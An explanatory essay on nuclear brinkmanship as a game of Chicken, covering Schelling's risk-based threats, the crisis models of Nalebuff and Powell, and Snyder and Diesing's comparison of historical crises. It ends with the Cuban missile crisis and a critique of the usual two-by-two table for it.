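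Schelling also compared brinkmanship to two climbers roped together near a cliff. If the cliff has a sharp edge, a climber can stand beside it safely, and the other can ignore his threat to jump. Schelling's brink is a curved slope that gets steeper toward the drop, and neither climber knows where he will start to slip. A climber who takes a few steps down it puts both in danger without having to claim that he wants to die, and the other can end the danger by agreeing to his demand.

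In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling altered the rules of chess to show the difference that chance makes. He added a fourth result, disaster, which carries a heavy penalty for both players. In his first version, disaster happens at once if one player's queen and the other player's knight are both across the centre line. Good players never reach it, because one of them would have to make the fatal move knowingly. The rule therefore works like an ordinary ban on moving the second piece across. For example, a player who gets a knight across first keeps the other's queen at home.

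In the second version, a referee rolls a die when both pieces are across, and again after each move while they stay there. A one means disaster. A player can now cross in spite of the other's knight, and the question is who will retreat first. The chance of disaster is 17 percent after one roll, 31 percent after two and 52 percent after four. Good players will sometimes end in disaster without either choosing it.

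Schelling remarked that Chicken nearly disappears without uncertainty. If both drivers knew each other's intentions and the exact point at which it became too late to turn, they could safely drive up to that point. Nothing on the way would frighten either of them into swerving, and whoever visibly committed first would win. But loose gravel, bad brakes and doubt about the other driver's reactions make every extra second dangerous, so each driver has a reason to give way before the last moment.

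The size of the risk matters most when a threat is meant to make the other side *do* something. A threat meant to prevent an action can be as large as its maker likes, barring accidents, because it is carried out only if the other side acts. But someone who wants an opponent to withdraw has to start the punishment and continue it until the opponent withdraws. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if it stops on the wrong number. Its owner can't switch it off until the opponent complies.

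Suppose the opponent needs a week to withdraw and starts immediately. If the daily risk of disaster is 1 percent, the chance of disaster during that week is 6.8 percent, and the owner's average payoff is 0.25. If the daily risk is 2 percent, the chance is 13 percent and the average payoff is −0.45, so the owner would have done better to compromise.

Governments don't own such boxes, but Schelling thought a small war could have much the same effect. People usually described the Western troops in Europe as a trip wire that would certainly set off a general war if Soviet forces attacked. Schelling instead pictured a series of wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily chance of detonation rising as the enemy advanced. On this view, a limited war can deter an attacker even if the defender expects to lose it. The losing side may even have a reason to make the war harder to control.

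The common advice to keep an enemy guessing is more useful when he is unsure whether a government that has put troops in the way could avoid a fight if it tried. If he is unsure only whether the government will want to fight when the time comes, he may reasonably conclude that it won't.

### One round of brinkmanship

How much risk should a driver accept before giving way? Suppose column thinks there is an even chance that row will yield in the coming round, which goes in this order:

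1. The drivers crash with probability r.
2. If they survive, row either yields or doesn't.
3. If row doesn't yield, column does.

Column gets −1 if he yields before the round starts. If he holds on and survives, he is equally likely to get 1 or −1, which averages 0. Disaster gives him −10 and happens with probability r, so his expected payoff from holding on is −10r, which is better than −1 as long as r is below 10 percent.

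The risk column should accept depends on whether row decides before or after the danger arrives. If row decides first, column wins half the time without running any risk, so he should accept up to a 22 percent chance of disaster. In the original order, if row yields with probability q, column's limit is 2q / (9 + 2q).

| Chance that row yields this round | Highest crash risk column should accept |
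|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 18% |

The last figure is column's critical risk. The lower figures show how quickly doubt about the other side reduces the risk worth running.

A driver who survives the round faces the same choice again, and the risk he has already run no longer counts. Suppose a player of the altered chess game has column's payoffs. If he is sure that his opponent will retreat after one roll of the die, he should accept the 17 percent risk. He should refuse two rolls, which carry a 31 percent risk. But if he accepts one roll, his opponent doesn't retreat, and he is now sure that the retreat will come after the next roll, he should accept that roll too. By deciding one roll at a time, he can therefore run a total risk that he would have refused at the start.

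### Why a faster crisis need not be deadlier

Now suppose both drivers can hold on for as long as they like, with a small chance of crashing every second. A driver gets −1 if he yields, 1 if the other yields and −10 if they crash, so compared with yielding, he gains 2 if the other yields and loses 9 if they crash. In the equilibrium where both are equally willing to wait or yield, each driver must therefore be 4.5 times as likely to yield in any second as the cars are to crash. The contest is then nine times as likely to end with a driver yielding as with a crash, so it ends in a crash 10 percent of the time and each driver wins 45 percent of the time.

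If the road becomes twice as slippery, each driver yields twice as fast and the chance of a crash is still 10 percent. Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, proved a similar result for nuclear crises. As Powell summarises it, when danger rises faster, states offset it by dropping out sooner, because they care about risk rather than time.

Each driver in this contest averages −1, the same as if he had yielded at the start. In the ordinary mixed equilibrium, they lose much less on average, mainly because they usually both swerve. Once a contest like this has begun, no compromise is possible, and it ends only when one driver yields or both crash.

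### Powell's auction

Powell's 2003 model adds uncertainty about the opponent. A crisis can end in three ways: one side backs down, the other does, or events get out of control. Each side decides how much risk it will run before it quits. Powell calls the most risk a side would run for a certain victory its *resolve*, and his formula for it is the same as the one for critical risk.

Powell compares the contest to an auction in which both sides bid risk. Suppose Blue would quit at a 5 percent risk of disaster and Red at 12 percent. The crisis lasts until the risk reaches 5 percent, when Blue quits and Red wins. Both sides have then run a 5 percent risk, and Red never has to run the 12 percent it was ready for. Powell calls this an all-pay, second-price auction because the loser's bid sets the risk that both sides run.

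If both sides know who is more resolute, there is no crisis. The less resolute side expects to be outbid, so it backs down at the start rather than run a risk for nothing. Powell's argument assumes that both expect the more resolute side to hold out. The reverse can also be an equilibrium, as in ordinary Chicken, with the less resolute side holding out and the more resolute side quitting. If Blue is less resolute but its bid is higher than Red's resolve, Red does best to quit at once, and Blue never has to run the risk.

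A crisis therefore needs real doubt about which side is more resolute, so that each can hope to outlast the other. As long as neither backs down, each learns that its opponent is tougher than it had thought, until one finds the risk too high or events get out of control.

In equilibrium, a side bids more if it is more resolute, if its opponent believes it is more resolute, or if it believes its opponent is weak. Bids are usually far below resolve, because raising a bid makes victory more likely but not certain. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A side whose resolve is 10 percent runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. The danger is greatest when the two sides seem about equally resolute, and it falls when either is clearly more resolute.

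Powell used the model to assess American missile defences. In the running example, a shield that halved the harm one driver would suffer in a crash would raise his critical risk from 18 to 33 percent, so he would hold on longer. Powell concluded that, unless the defences were extremely effective, they would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States, because Washington would press its interests harder.

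### Why the more resolute side can lose

In two of Powell's earlier models, states take turns in a bargaining contest without knowing each other's resolve. In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), Powell found that the state with the weakest resolve sometimes wins, and that some states are more likely to escalate against a more resolute opponent. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), he found that a state may become less likely to win as its resolve increases. He concluded that calling brinkmanship a contest of resolve is misleading.

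Wrong beliefs are the simplest reason the more resolute side can lose. The table applies the one-round calculation to two governments. Red has the usual payoffs. Blue values winning at 2 and a crash at −8, so it is more resolute than Red.

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | 18% | 30% |
| Its estimate of the chance that the other yields this round | 60% | 25% |
| Highest risk it should accept this round | 12% | 9.7% |

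If the next round carries an 11 percent risk of disaster, Blue yields and Red wins. Blue would accept a greater risk than Red would for a certain victory, but Red has the more fearsome reputation.

Oddly, greater resolve can also reduce a side's chance of winning when both sides use mixed strategies. If winning is now worth 3 to row in the example of the two drivers who hold on second by second, his critical risk rises from 18 to 31 percent. Row now gains 4 if column yields, so column has to yield only half as often to keep him willing to wait. Row's chance of winning falls from 45 to 29 percent, while column's rises to 58 percent.

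This is O'Neill's objection to the mixed equilibrium, applied to a new setting. The same doubt applies if both drivers can see the difference between them. In Powell's 2003 model, a more resolute side always presses harder, so the finding that resolve can be a handicap seems to depend on how the crisis unfolds, while the finding that a weaker side can win on reputation does not.

Powell's 1988 model also shows that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. Suppose Red always gives way because it wrongly thinks Blue is far tougher. If Red learns that they are about equally tough, it may hold on. *We haven't got but one more day* (2023), by Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, applies a model with two-sided uncertainty to the Cuban missile crisis.

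### When using more force also adds risk

Military strength has no effect in the auction, where the sides compete only by accepting risk. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) changed this by letting a challenger choose how much force to use, with more force bringing more nuclear risk. The more likely the defender is to be more resolute, the less force the challenger uses. If each extra unit of force adds more nuclear risk, large conflicts become less likely, but small ones become more likely. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that to escape this trade-off, a challenger needs a conventional operation that can succeed without crossing the limits the challenger wants to keep.

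In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, by contrast, Schram (2025) concludes that a state may use more force to end a war before an accident makes it nuclear. In his model, a war between evenly matched armies lasts longer, which leaves more time for accidents. If an even war is ten times as likely to end conventionally as to go nuclear, the chance of a nuclear exchange is 9 percent. If one side instead has a 90 percent chance of winning, the war ends almost three times as fast and the chance of a nuclear exchange falls to 3.5 percent. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively.

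In Nalebuff's model, states can quit at any moment, so they quit sooner when the danger grows faster. In Schram's model, states can't make any decisions once the war has started, so a longer war means a larger total risk. Real wars probably fall somewhere between the two, since governments can stop fighting but can rarely do so immediately.

### Do leaders lose control of the last decision?

Pauly and McDermott object that accidents don't start nuclear wars by themselves. Unless somebody has built a doomsday machine, a leader still has to choose to use nuclear weapons, even after a false alarm or an unauthorised attack. Powell made a similar point in 1985, writing that the threat "relies on a particular irrational act". If both leaders are certain to stay rational and in control, the last step isn't left to chance, and a threat based on chance gives neither any leverage.

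Pauly and McDermott think the threat works because the leader's choice is unpredictable. In their account, a leader may overreact to an accident, lose self-control after a humiliation or provocation, or misread the motives behind unauthorized acts by a rival's subordinates. Rivals know this about each other and fear it. Ordinary anger and fear are enough to make the threat work, so no leader has to pretend to be mad, as Nixon did.

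They also say that Schelling's theory "discounts humans", which seems too harsh. His 1960 chapter lists panic, misunderstanding and misuse of authority among the sources of chance, and he noted that a decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room. The criticism fits some later models better. In Powell's auction, for example, the risk of disaster grows with time, and a leader can only decide when to quit.

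A leader's control over the last step reduces the risk of disaster but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. If there is a 20 percent chance of a serious incident this week and a 10 percent chance that a leader would respond to it disastrously, the total risk is 2 percent. In the one-round calculation, that is enough to make column yield if he thinks the chance of row yielding first is below about 9 percent.

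If leaders stay in control, they can still inflict limited damage on each other. Powell (1989), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, models states that do this deliberately to make the threat of further damage believable, so neither side has to rely on losing control.

Another objection is that real leaders are cautious. The political scientist Richard Betts described Schelling's strategy as one of maximising risk, and Trachtenberg thought it implied leaders eager to outbid each other. Powell replies that each side in his model raises the risk reluctantly, because backing down seems worse at that moment. He thinks Betts's and Trachtenberg's historical findings fit this description. Caution would count against the model only if leaders refused to accept any risk.

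Misjudging the danger is a more serious problem, because Nalebuff's result depends on both sides knowing how fast the risk is growing. If the two drivers who hold on second by second both think the road is half as dangerous as it is, each yields half as fast as he would if he knew the true risk, and the chance of a crash rises from 10 to 18 percent. If they think it is twice as dangerous, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

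Experience may not correct the error, because a government that has come through several crises unharmed may decide they were never very dangerous. Schelling compared this inference to surviving one round of Russian roulette and concluding that the game is safe.

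## How did Glenn Snyder use Chicken to explain international crises?

Glenn Snyder used Chicken to model confrontations in which each government tries to make the other back down, and the Prisoner's Dilemma to model rivalries that grow out of mutual fear, such as arms races. He warned that the two situations call for opposite policies. He and Paul Diesing then compared these and other models with sixteen real crises. In some crises, only one side had the preferences of a Chicken player, while the other preferred fighting to giving way.

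### Fear and testing

Snyder's 1971 article compares arms races and crises by what each side wants and most fears. Two states in an arms race would both prefer to stop, but neither dares to stop alone. In a crisis, at least one side wants to take something from the other or to stop the other from taking something, and the danger of war restrains both.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
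| Typical situation | Arms races, the search for allies | Crises and showdowns |
| Each side's aim | To be safe from the other | To make the other give way |
| Each side's worst outcome | Holding back while the other doesn't | War |
| Useful tactics | Reassurance, which creates trust | Threats and commitments, which create fear |

Fear can drive a contest between states that don't want anything from each other. Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that without an international sovereign, even states content with the status quo find it hard to reach goals they share. In O'Neill's summary, each side makes itself safer in ways that make the other less safe. The dilemma would disappear if somebody invented a weapon that was useless for attack.

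Snyder thought that governments could do great harm by mistaking Chicken for the Prisoner's Dilemma, or the reverse. Firmness provokes a frightened opponent, who takes it as proof of hostile plans, while concessions encourage an opponent who is testing how far he can go.

The same threat from Blue can have opposite effects on Red, depending on Red's payoffs. With the payoffs in the running example (win 1, compromise 0, lose −1, crash −10), Red stands firm when it thinks the chance that Blue will stand firm is below 10 percent. Now suppose that Red is frightened and would rather see both sides hold back than win. It gets 1 if both hold back, 0 if it alone stands firm, −0.5 if both stand firm and −1 if it alone holds back. This Red stands firm when it thinks the chance that Blue will do so is *above* two-thirds.

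A threat that raises Red's estimate from 5 to 80 percent therefore makes Red back off if it is testing its opponent, but dig in if it is frightened. If a concession lowers the estimate from 80 to 5 percent, a frightened Red calms down, while a Red that is testing its opponent is tempted to keep going.

The frightened Red has the payoffs of the *Stag Hunt* rather than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, both sides holding back is an equilibrium, and so is both standing firm. Jervis used this game to model the security dilemma, and O'Neill notes that political scientists recognised its importance before game theorists did. Snyder's warning seems to fit the Stag Hunt, or a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same states play many times, better than it fits the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where threats and concessions make no difference.

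A government usually has to act before it knows which kind of opponent it faces. Suppose Red reads Blue's stance correctly and responds to it. Standing firm gives Blue a payoff of 1 if Red is testing it and −10 if Red is frightened, while conceding gives −1 and 0 respectively. Blue should stand firm only if it is more than 83 percent sure that Red is testing it. If Blue's payoff for war were −0.5 instead of −10, that threshold would fall to 20 percent.

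Two advisers can agree about the opponent and still recommend opposite policies because they disagree about how bad a war would be. Snyder and Diesing (1977) set out a hard-line and a soft-line position, and so did Lockhart's *Problems in the Management and Resolution of International Conflicts* (1977). Lockhart treats misreading the situation as only one of several problems. Leaders may also dislike the strategy the situation requires, or may understand it but fail to win support for it at home.

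### The Buffalo crisis studies

Snyder and Diesing's book, *Conflict Among Nations*, came out of the Center for International Conflict Studies, which the University at Buffalo founded in 1967 with Snyder as director. According to *The Deterrence Project*, five faculty members, one research associate and five graduate students wrote the case studies, some of them book-length. They wrote up thirteen crises in depth and studied three more without fully developing them: Bosnia in 1908, the United States and Japan in 1940–41, and the nuclear alert during the Middle East war of 1973.

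The sixteen crises span seventy-five years. Snyder and Diesing compared them with game theory and with theories of bargaining, decision-making, information processing and the international system. They described an acute crisis as a sequence in which some event provokes a government, the government issues a challenge, and resistance to the challenge produces a confrontation.

To draw a two-by-two table for a crisis, an analyst has to decide what standing firm and giving way meant in that case, and then how each government ranked the four outcomes. These rankings can be hard to establish. Lockhart ran into several difficulties in classifying about fifteen conflicts by the preferences of their dominant decision-makers.

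- **Leaders of one government may disagree.** In the Agadir crisis of 1911, the German foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, would rather have fought than lost, but the Kaiser wouldn't. Each of them controlled German policy at some point in the crisis.
- **Preferences can change as a conflict goes on.** Lockhart thought that Hitler was playing Chicken when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, but would rather have fought than given way by the time of the Munich crisis in 1938.
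- **Escalation can change them too.** In the Berlin crisis of 1958–62, both sides would rather have given way than fought. Lockhart suspected that this might have changed once people started shooting.

### Called Bluff

If both sides are irresolute, the game is Chicken, and if both are resolute, it is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Snyder and Diesing used the name *Called Bluff* for the game between a resolute player and an irresolute one. In the running example, suppose that a crash costs the row player only 0.5:

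| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row goes straight** | 1, −1 | −0.5, −10 |

The row player does better by going straight whatever the column player does, and the column player's best response is to swerve. Called Bluff therefore has one equilibrium, in which the column player, the irresolute side, loses.

In Called Bluff, as in Powell's auction, there is no crisis if both sides know who is more resolute. A crisis requires a mistake, most obviously column misjudging row's resolve.

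Suppose column thinks there is a 90 percent chance that row is irresolute, and that an irresolute row gives in at once two times out of three. A challenge then succeeds immediately 60 percent of the time. If column retreats whenever row resists, his average payoff is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the challenge is worth making. But out of every 100 rows, 40 would resist, and 10 of those would be resolute. So row's resistance raises the chance that he is resolute from 10 to 25 percent. That is above column's critical risk of 18 percent, so he should back down. Column has acted rationally throughout, although an observer would say that row had called his bluff.

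Another asymmetric game, *Bully*, arises if the resolute side would rather fight than compromise. The bully goes straight whatever the other side does, so an irresolute opponent loses, just as in Called Bluff. But the resolute player in Called Bluff prefers a compromise to a fight, so a mediator who could guarantee a compromise would have something to offer him, while a bully would turn it down.

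An ally can change which game two governments are playing. In a speech in Tangier in 1905, the Kaiser refused to recognise any special position for France in Morocco. The French cabinet was conciliatory at first and even dismissed its anti-German foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé. Germany still insisted on an international conference, probably hoping to break up France's new friendship with Britain. When the conference met at Algeciras in 1906, Britain and other countries supported France, leaving Germany isolated. The French bargained hard and won recognition of their special position.

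Lockhart concluded that Germany was irresolute throughout, while France was resolute only with British support. In the running example, British support would raise France's payoff for a crash from −10 to −0.5. That turns a game of Chicken, which either side could win, into a game of Called Bluff that Germany loses. Germany's persistence after Delcassé's fall also looks like what Snyder expected of a testing opponent who has just received a concession.

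### Who gave way

The table uses Lockhart's judgements of which governments would rather have fought than given way.

| Crisis | Resolute | Irresolute | Who gave way, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashoda, 1898 | Britain | France | France, whose small force had no chance against the British |
| Morocco, 1905–06 | France, once Britain supported it | Germany | Germany, which had no support at the conference |
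| Bosnia, 1908–09 | Austria-Hungary | Russia | Russia, which was too weak to fight |
| Agadir, 1911 | France; Kiderlen-Wächter | The Kaiser | Germany accepted French control of Morocco in return for land in central Africa |
| Balkan wars, 1912–13 | Austria-Hungary | Russia | Russia, which wouldn't fight for Serbia's claim to a port |
| July 1914 | Both sides | | Neither, and the First World War began |
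| Rhineland, 1936, and annexation of Austria, 1938 | | Both sides | Britain and France, which didn't want to fight over either |
| Munich, 1938 | Germany | Britain and France | Britain and France, to avoid a war |
| Poland, 1939 | Both sides | | Neither, and the Second World War began |
| Berlin, 1948–49 | | Both sides | The Soviet Union, after the Western airlift succeeded |
| Berlin, 1958–62 | | Both sides | Soviet leaders let their deadlines pass, and Western troops stayed |
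| Cuba, 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | The Soviet Union, to avoid a war, in return for American promises |
| Vietnam War | North Vietnam; the United States at first | The United States later | The United States, as the war grew too costly |
| Middle East, 1973 | | United States and Soviet Union | Neither sent troops to fight, and the two powers backed a ceasefire |

In every conflict where one side was clearly resolute and the other clearly irresolute, the irresolute side gave way. Both European crises between two resolute sides ended in a world war. The model's close fit with history is somewhat suspicious, especially if the analyst knew the outcomes before judging the preferences.

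The outcomes of the Chicken cases are less consistent. Germany moved first in the Rhineland and won, but the Soviet Union moved first in Berlin in 1948 and lost. We would expect this because Chicken has two pure equilibria, so the players' preferences alone can't determine who wins. In both cases, the side that already had troops in the disputed place kept it.

Lockhart couldn't think of a clear case in which two irresolute governments had blundered into war. The closest example he found was the behaviour of Germany's civilian leaders in 1914, after they realised that Britain would support France. He used examples from Berlin to show that some Chicken crises instead turned into long periods of stalling.

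### A Chicken crisis: Berlin, 1948–49

After the Second World War, American, British and French troops occupied the western half of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. In June 1948, the three Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones as a step toward a West German state. The Soviet Union responded by closing the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, where about two million people lived.

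During the blockade, the Western governments could give up either the city or their plans for Germany, or they could send an armed convoy and dare Soviet troops to stop it. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, wanted to send the convoy. Washington refused because the Soviet Union might not have given way and Western forces in Germany were much weaker than Soviet ones.

Western governments instead flew in food and coal. Soviet forces could have stopped the aircraft, but only by shooting them down. In Schelling's terms, the airlift gave the last clear chance to avoid a war back to the Soviet Union. Soviet pilots harassed some of the planes, but the Soviet government never ordered an all-out attack.

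Neither government was willing to fire first, which fits a game between two irresolute players. The outcome depended on who could wait longer. At first, Soviet leaders could reasonably expect that aircraft couldn't supply a city through the winter. Once they did, the Western powers no longer lost much by waiting, while their ban on trade with the Soviet zone was hurting the Soviet side. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949 in return for a meeting of foreign ministers, and the West German state came into being the same month.

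The two-by-two table leaves out the airlift, the move that decided the Berlin crisis. In June 1948, an analyst would probably have listed the Western choices as leaving the city or forcing the road open, and would have predicted either a retreat or a serious risk of war.

### A called bluff: Bosnia, 1908–09

Austria-Hungary had governed Bosnia and Herzegovina since 1878, although the provinces still belonged to Turkey in name. In 1908, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Alois von Aehrenthal, made a secret agreement with his Russian counterpart, Alexander Izvolsky. Russia would accept the annexation of the provinces, and Austria-Hungary would support Russia's wish to send warships through the Turkish Straits. Izvolsky expected an international conference to settle both matters together, but Aehrenthal announced the annexation in October, before Izvolsky had secured anything in return.

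Serbia, which wanted the provinces for itself, demanded territory as compensation. The Russian government disowned Izvolsky's agreement and backed the Serbs. For some months, Russia and Serbia stood firm. Aehrenthal paid off Turkey and then demanded that Serbia accept the annexation, demobilise and reduce its army, while Austrian generals prepared an invasion. In March 1909, Germany demanded a plain yes or no from Russia on whether it would accept the annexation. Russia said yes, and Serbia, now without a protector, gave way too.

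Russia had good reasons to prefer backing down to fighting. Japan had defeated it in 1905, a revolution had nearly toppled the Tsar the same year, and Russian officials generally believed the regime wouldn't survive another lost war. France, Russia's ally, stayed out of the quarrel. Aehrenthal also had documents showing that Izvolsky had agreed to the annexation beforehand. Russia's support for Serbia had been a bluff, and Germany's question meant Russia could no longer delay.

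Under Lockhart's labels, the 1908 crisis between Austria-Hungary and Russia is clearly a Called Bluff, but Snyder and Diesing's table for it has two pure equilibria. In a game like that, Austria-Hungary's best move depends on Russia's, so Austria-Hungary can't have been resolute in the sense used here. The two classifications may describe different moments of the crisis. If Snyder and Diesing's table is right, preferences alone don't explain why Russia lost. Snyder and Diesing didn't say why the two governments reached one equilibrium rather than the other.

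In July 1914, Austria-Hungary moved against Serbia again and expected Russia to give way as before. But Russia had rearmed, and France now firmly supported it. On July 29, after Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia, Russia ordered a partial mobilisation as a warning. Vienna still treated Russia as the irresolute player it had faced in 1909.

### Coercion, accommodation and second thoughts

Leng and Walker (1982), in *Comparing Two Studies of Crisis Bargaining*, used coded records of governments' actions to test Snyder and Diesing's account. They found strong support for the claim that both sides become more coercive during the confrontation, but little support for the claim that the type of game determines their strategies after the turning point.

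Accommodation often comes late, and it can come from the winner. At Fashoda, a small French expedition had occupied a post in a part of the Sudan that Britain claimed. Britain insisted that the French leave, but it made concessions on procedure so that the withdrawal would be less humiliating. Such concessions give the loser less reason to hold out. If they raise France's payoff for losing from −1 to −0.5, France's critical risk falls from 18 to 14 percent, and Britain still gets the withdrawal it demanded.

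Aehrenthal imposed a harsh defeat on Russia in 1909, and Russian resentment of it is one of the usual explanations for Russia's firmness in 1914. A single game of Chicken can't include this effect, because the loser never gets another turn.

Firmness followed by accommodation works only if each side corrects its early mistakes about the other. Snyder and Diesing called a change of course during a crisis a *strategy revision*. In their account, leaders start with an image of the opponent and fit new information into it, so they revise their strategy only when the contrary evidence becomes overwhelming. Lockhart distinguishes this long-standing image from the expectations leaders form during a particular crisis. Leaders who still see the opponent as hostile may discover that its aims in this dispute are limited, and settle on that basis.

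Russia's warning of July 29 shows how the same evidence can change one government's mind and not another's. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, concluded that Russia was serious and urged Vienna to stop its army at Belgrade and talk to the Russians. The Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, believed he could keep Russia talking while his country's army crushed Serbia. Russia ordered a general mobilisation the next day, and Germany declared war on Russia on August 1.

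In the Called Bluff example, Column needed only one refusal to change his mind because he knew how often an irresolute opponent would resist at first. Berchtold did not know how often a bluffing Russia would resist. He could explain its partial mobilisation as a bluff, and he had seen Russia bluff before.

### Can the model fail?

Preferences inferred from a crisis's outcome can't test the model, because they will always fit that outcome. For example, an analyst might conclude that France would rather lose than fight because it gave way at Fashoda. Using that preference to explain why France gave way is circular. O'Neill makes a similar point about game models of past events. Modelers can't claim credit for predicting a result that is already on record, though he grants that a game gives a useful structure to the story of each side's decisions.

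The same behaviour can also fit more than one set of preferences. The political scientist Jack Levy argued that Austria-Hungary's determined efforts to avoid mediation in 1914 showed that it preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace. The historian William Jannen thinks it avoided mediation because it didn't believe Russia would intervene. A clearer Russian warning could have prevented the war if Jannen is right, but might not have helped if Levy is.

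The best defence of Snyder and Diesing's approach is that an analyst can use evidence other than the outcome. Russia's weakness in 1909 was obvious across Europe before Russia gave way, and officials leave letters and minutes that record what they feared. Changes within a crisis also help. In 1905–06, France was conciliatory at first and bargained hard after Britain had shown its support. An analyst could have predicted this change knowing only that France had gained an ally's support. The model passed this test, but the test is modest because a theory that stronger states bargain harder would predict the same thing.

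Some researchers have tried to measure preferences directly. O'Neill's survey describes one who interviewed Greek students about the Cyprus dispute but couldn't reach Turkish ones. Another, Scott Plous, sent questionnaires about nuclear arms reductions to every member of the American Senate, the Israeli and Australian parliaments and the Soviet Politburo. Thirty-two senators returned data, and the Politburo didn't reply. O'Neill also thinks Snyder and Diesing's text makes more sense if one reads the moves in their tables as sequential.

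In 2000, Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour instead fixed most of the players' preferences beforehand using general assumptions, such as that a government would rather win at a low level of conflict than a high one. In their game, one side makes a demand, and the other can concede, resist in a limited way or escalate. The side that made the demand can then escalate or stop. Neither knows exactly how resolute the other is.

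One game of this kind can account for both the 1909 and 1914 crises. In 1909, Russia conceded because it wasn't willing to resist at any level. In 1914, its limited resistance surprised Vienna. Vienna would have stopped if it had thought that a government willing to mobilise partially would probably also go to war, but it escalated because it thought Russia probably wouldn't.

Because the same rules have to cover both crises, an analyst has less freedom to adjust them to each result. But under the conditions that Zagare and Kilgour consider most relevant, an equilibrium in which the defender never resists always exists alongside another, often one in which the defender sometimes resists. The analyst still has to use the historical record to decide which equilibrium the governments were playing.

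## Was the Cuban missile crisis a game of Chicken?

The Cuban missile crisis was a game of Chicken on the Soviet side, since Soviet leaders wanted to keep their missiles in Cuba but would rather remove them than fight a nuclear war. It is less clear whether American preferences fit the game. The usual two-by-two table also leaves out the deal that ended the crisis and the accidents that could have started a war neither leader wanted.

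### Thirteen days in October 1962

Slantchev calls the crisis arguably the most dangerous confrontation between nuclear powers during the Cold War. It began when the Soviet Union secretly started installing about 40 nuclear missiles in Cuba, some with enough range to hit most large American cities. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to deter an American invasion of Cuba, make up for his shortage of missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil, and pressure the West over Berlin. He expected President John F. Kennedy to accept the missiles once they were in place.

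On October 16, Kennedy saw photographs of the launch sites taken by a U-2 spy plane. He kept the discovery secret for six days while a group of advisers, later known as ExComm, debated what to do. At first they discussed only air strikes and an invasion. Opinion moved toward a naval blockade, partly because the military chiefs wanted a massive air attack and thought a small one would be worse than none. On October 22, Kennedy announced the blockade on television and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

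The Presidium, the top decision-making body in Moscow, resolved that same day not to let the crisis lead to war. It told the ships carrying the most sensitive cargo to stop or turn back. By October 25, it was willing to give up the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, but it wanted to look for better terms first. The American government did not know about any of these decisions.

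Khrushchev offered that exchange in a private letter on October 26. The next day he sent a second, public letter that also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. ExComm suspected that hard-liners had forced him to write it, but the Presidium had approved both letters.

On October 27, Kennedy and Khrushchev were losing control of events. A Soviet commander in Cuba, who read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended, had his men shoot down a U-2. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Fidel Castro had ordered Cuban gunners to fire on American planes and refused the Soviet ambassador's request to cancel the order. At sea, American ships dropped signalling charges to make Soviet submarines surface. The Navy didn't know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, according to Burr and Blanton's *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile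 Crisis* (2002).

Accounts differ on how close the submarine B-59 came to firing its nuclear torpedo. In a recollection translated by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the submarine's commander raged that his crew would die but sink the Americans. He then consulted two officers, including Vasili Arkhipov, and surfaced. In the best-known version, all three had to agree before firing, and Arkhipov refused.

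In testimony that the National Security Archive also published, Arkhipov said that while the submarine was on the surface, an American plane's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge. He thought the commander could have dived by instinct, believing he was under attack. In a newer account that Dixit and colleagues summarise, the commander did order a dive and told his men to prepare the torpedo. Arkhipov, still outside because a colleague had got stuck in the tower, saw the Americans signal an apology and told the commander, who cancelled the order.

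In Washington, ExComm was planning an air strike for October 29 or 30 and expected an invasion to follow. On the evening of October 27, the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, made the Soviet ambassador an offer. The United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would remove the Jupiters within a few months, if the Soviet Union kept their removal secret. He wanted an answer within a day. On October 28, Khrushchev announced over the radio that he would withdraw the missiles, but the two governments argued about the details until November 20.

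### The crisis in a two-by-two table

*Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* (Brams, 2001) presents the usual table, then argues against it. The first number in each cell is the American rank for that outcome, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | Soviet Union withdraws missiles | Soviet Union keeps missiles |
|---|---|---|
| **United States blockades** | Compromise: 3, 3 | Soviet victory: 2, 4 |
| **United States launches air strike** | American victory: 4, 2 | Nuclear war: 1, 1 |

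The order of preferences that Chicken assigns to the Soviet side fits the record fairly well. Khrushchev would have liked to keep the missiles, and the Presidium's decision of October 22 shows that it would rather back down than go to war. It might have fought for Cuba itself, though. It twice drafted orders allowing the Soviet commander there to use short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion, but sent neither.

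The American ranks are harder to defend. They imply that Washington most wanted to bomb missiles that the Soviet Union was already removing. Kennedy didn't want this, since he offered to lift the blockade if the missiles left. Robert Kennedy warned that a surprise attack would look like "a Pearl Harbor in reverse". The table's ranking describes the president less well than it does the air force chief, General Curtis LeMay, who still wanted to attack after Khrushchev had given in.

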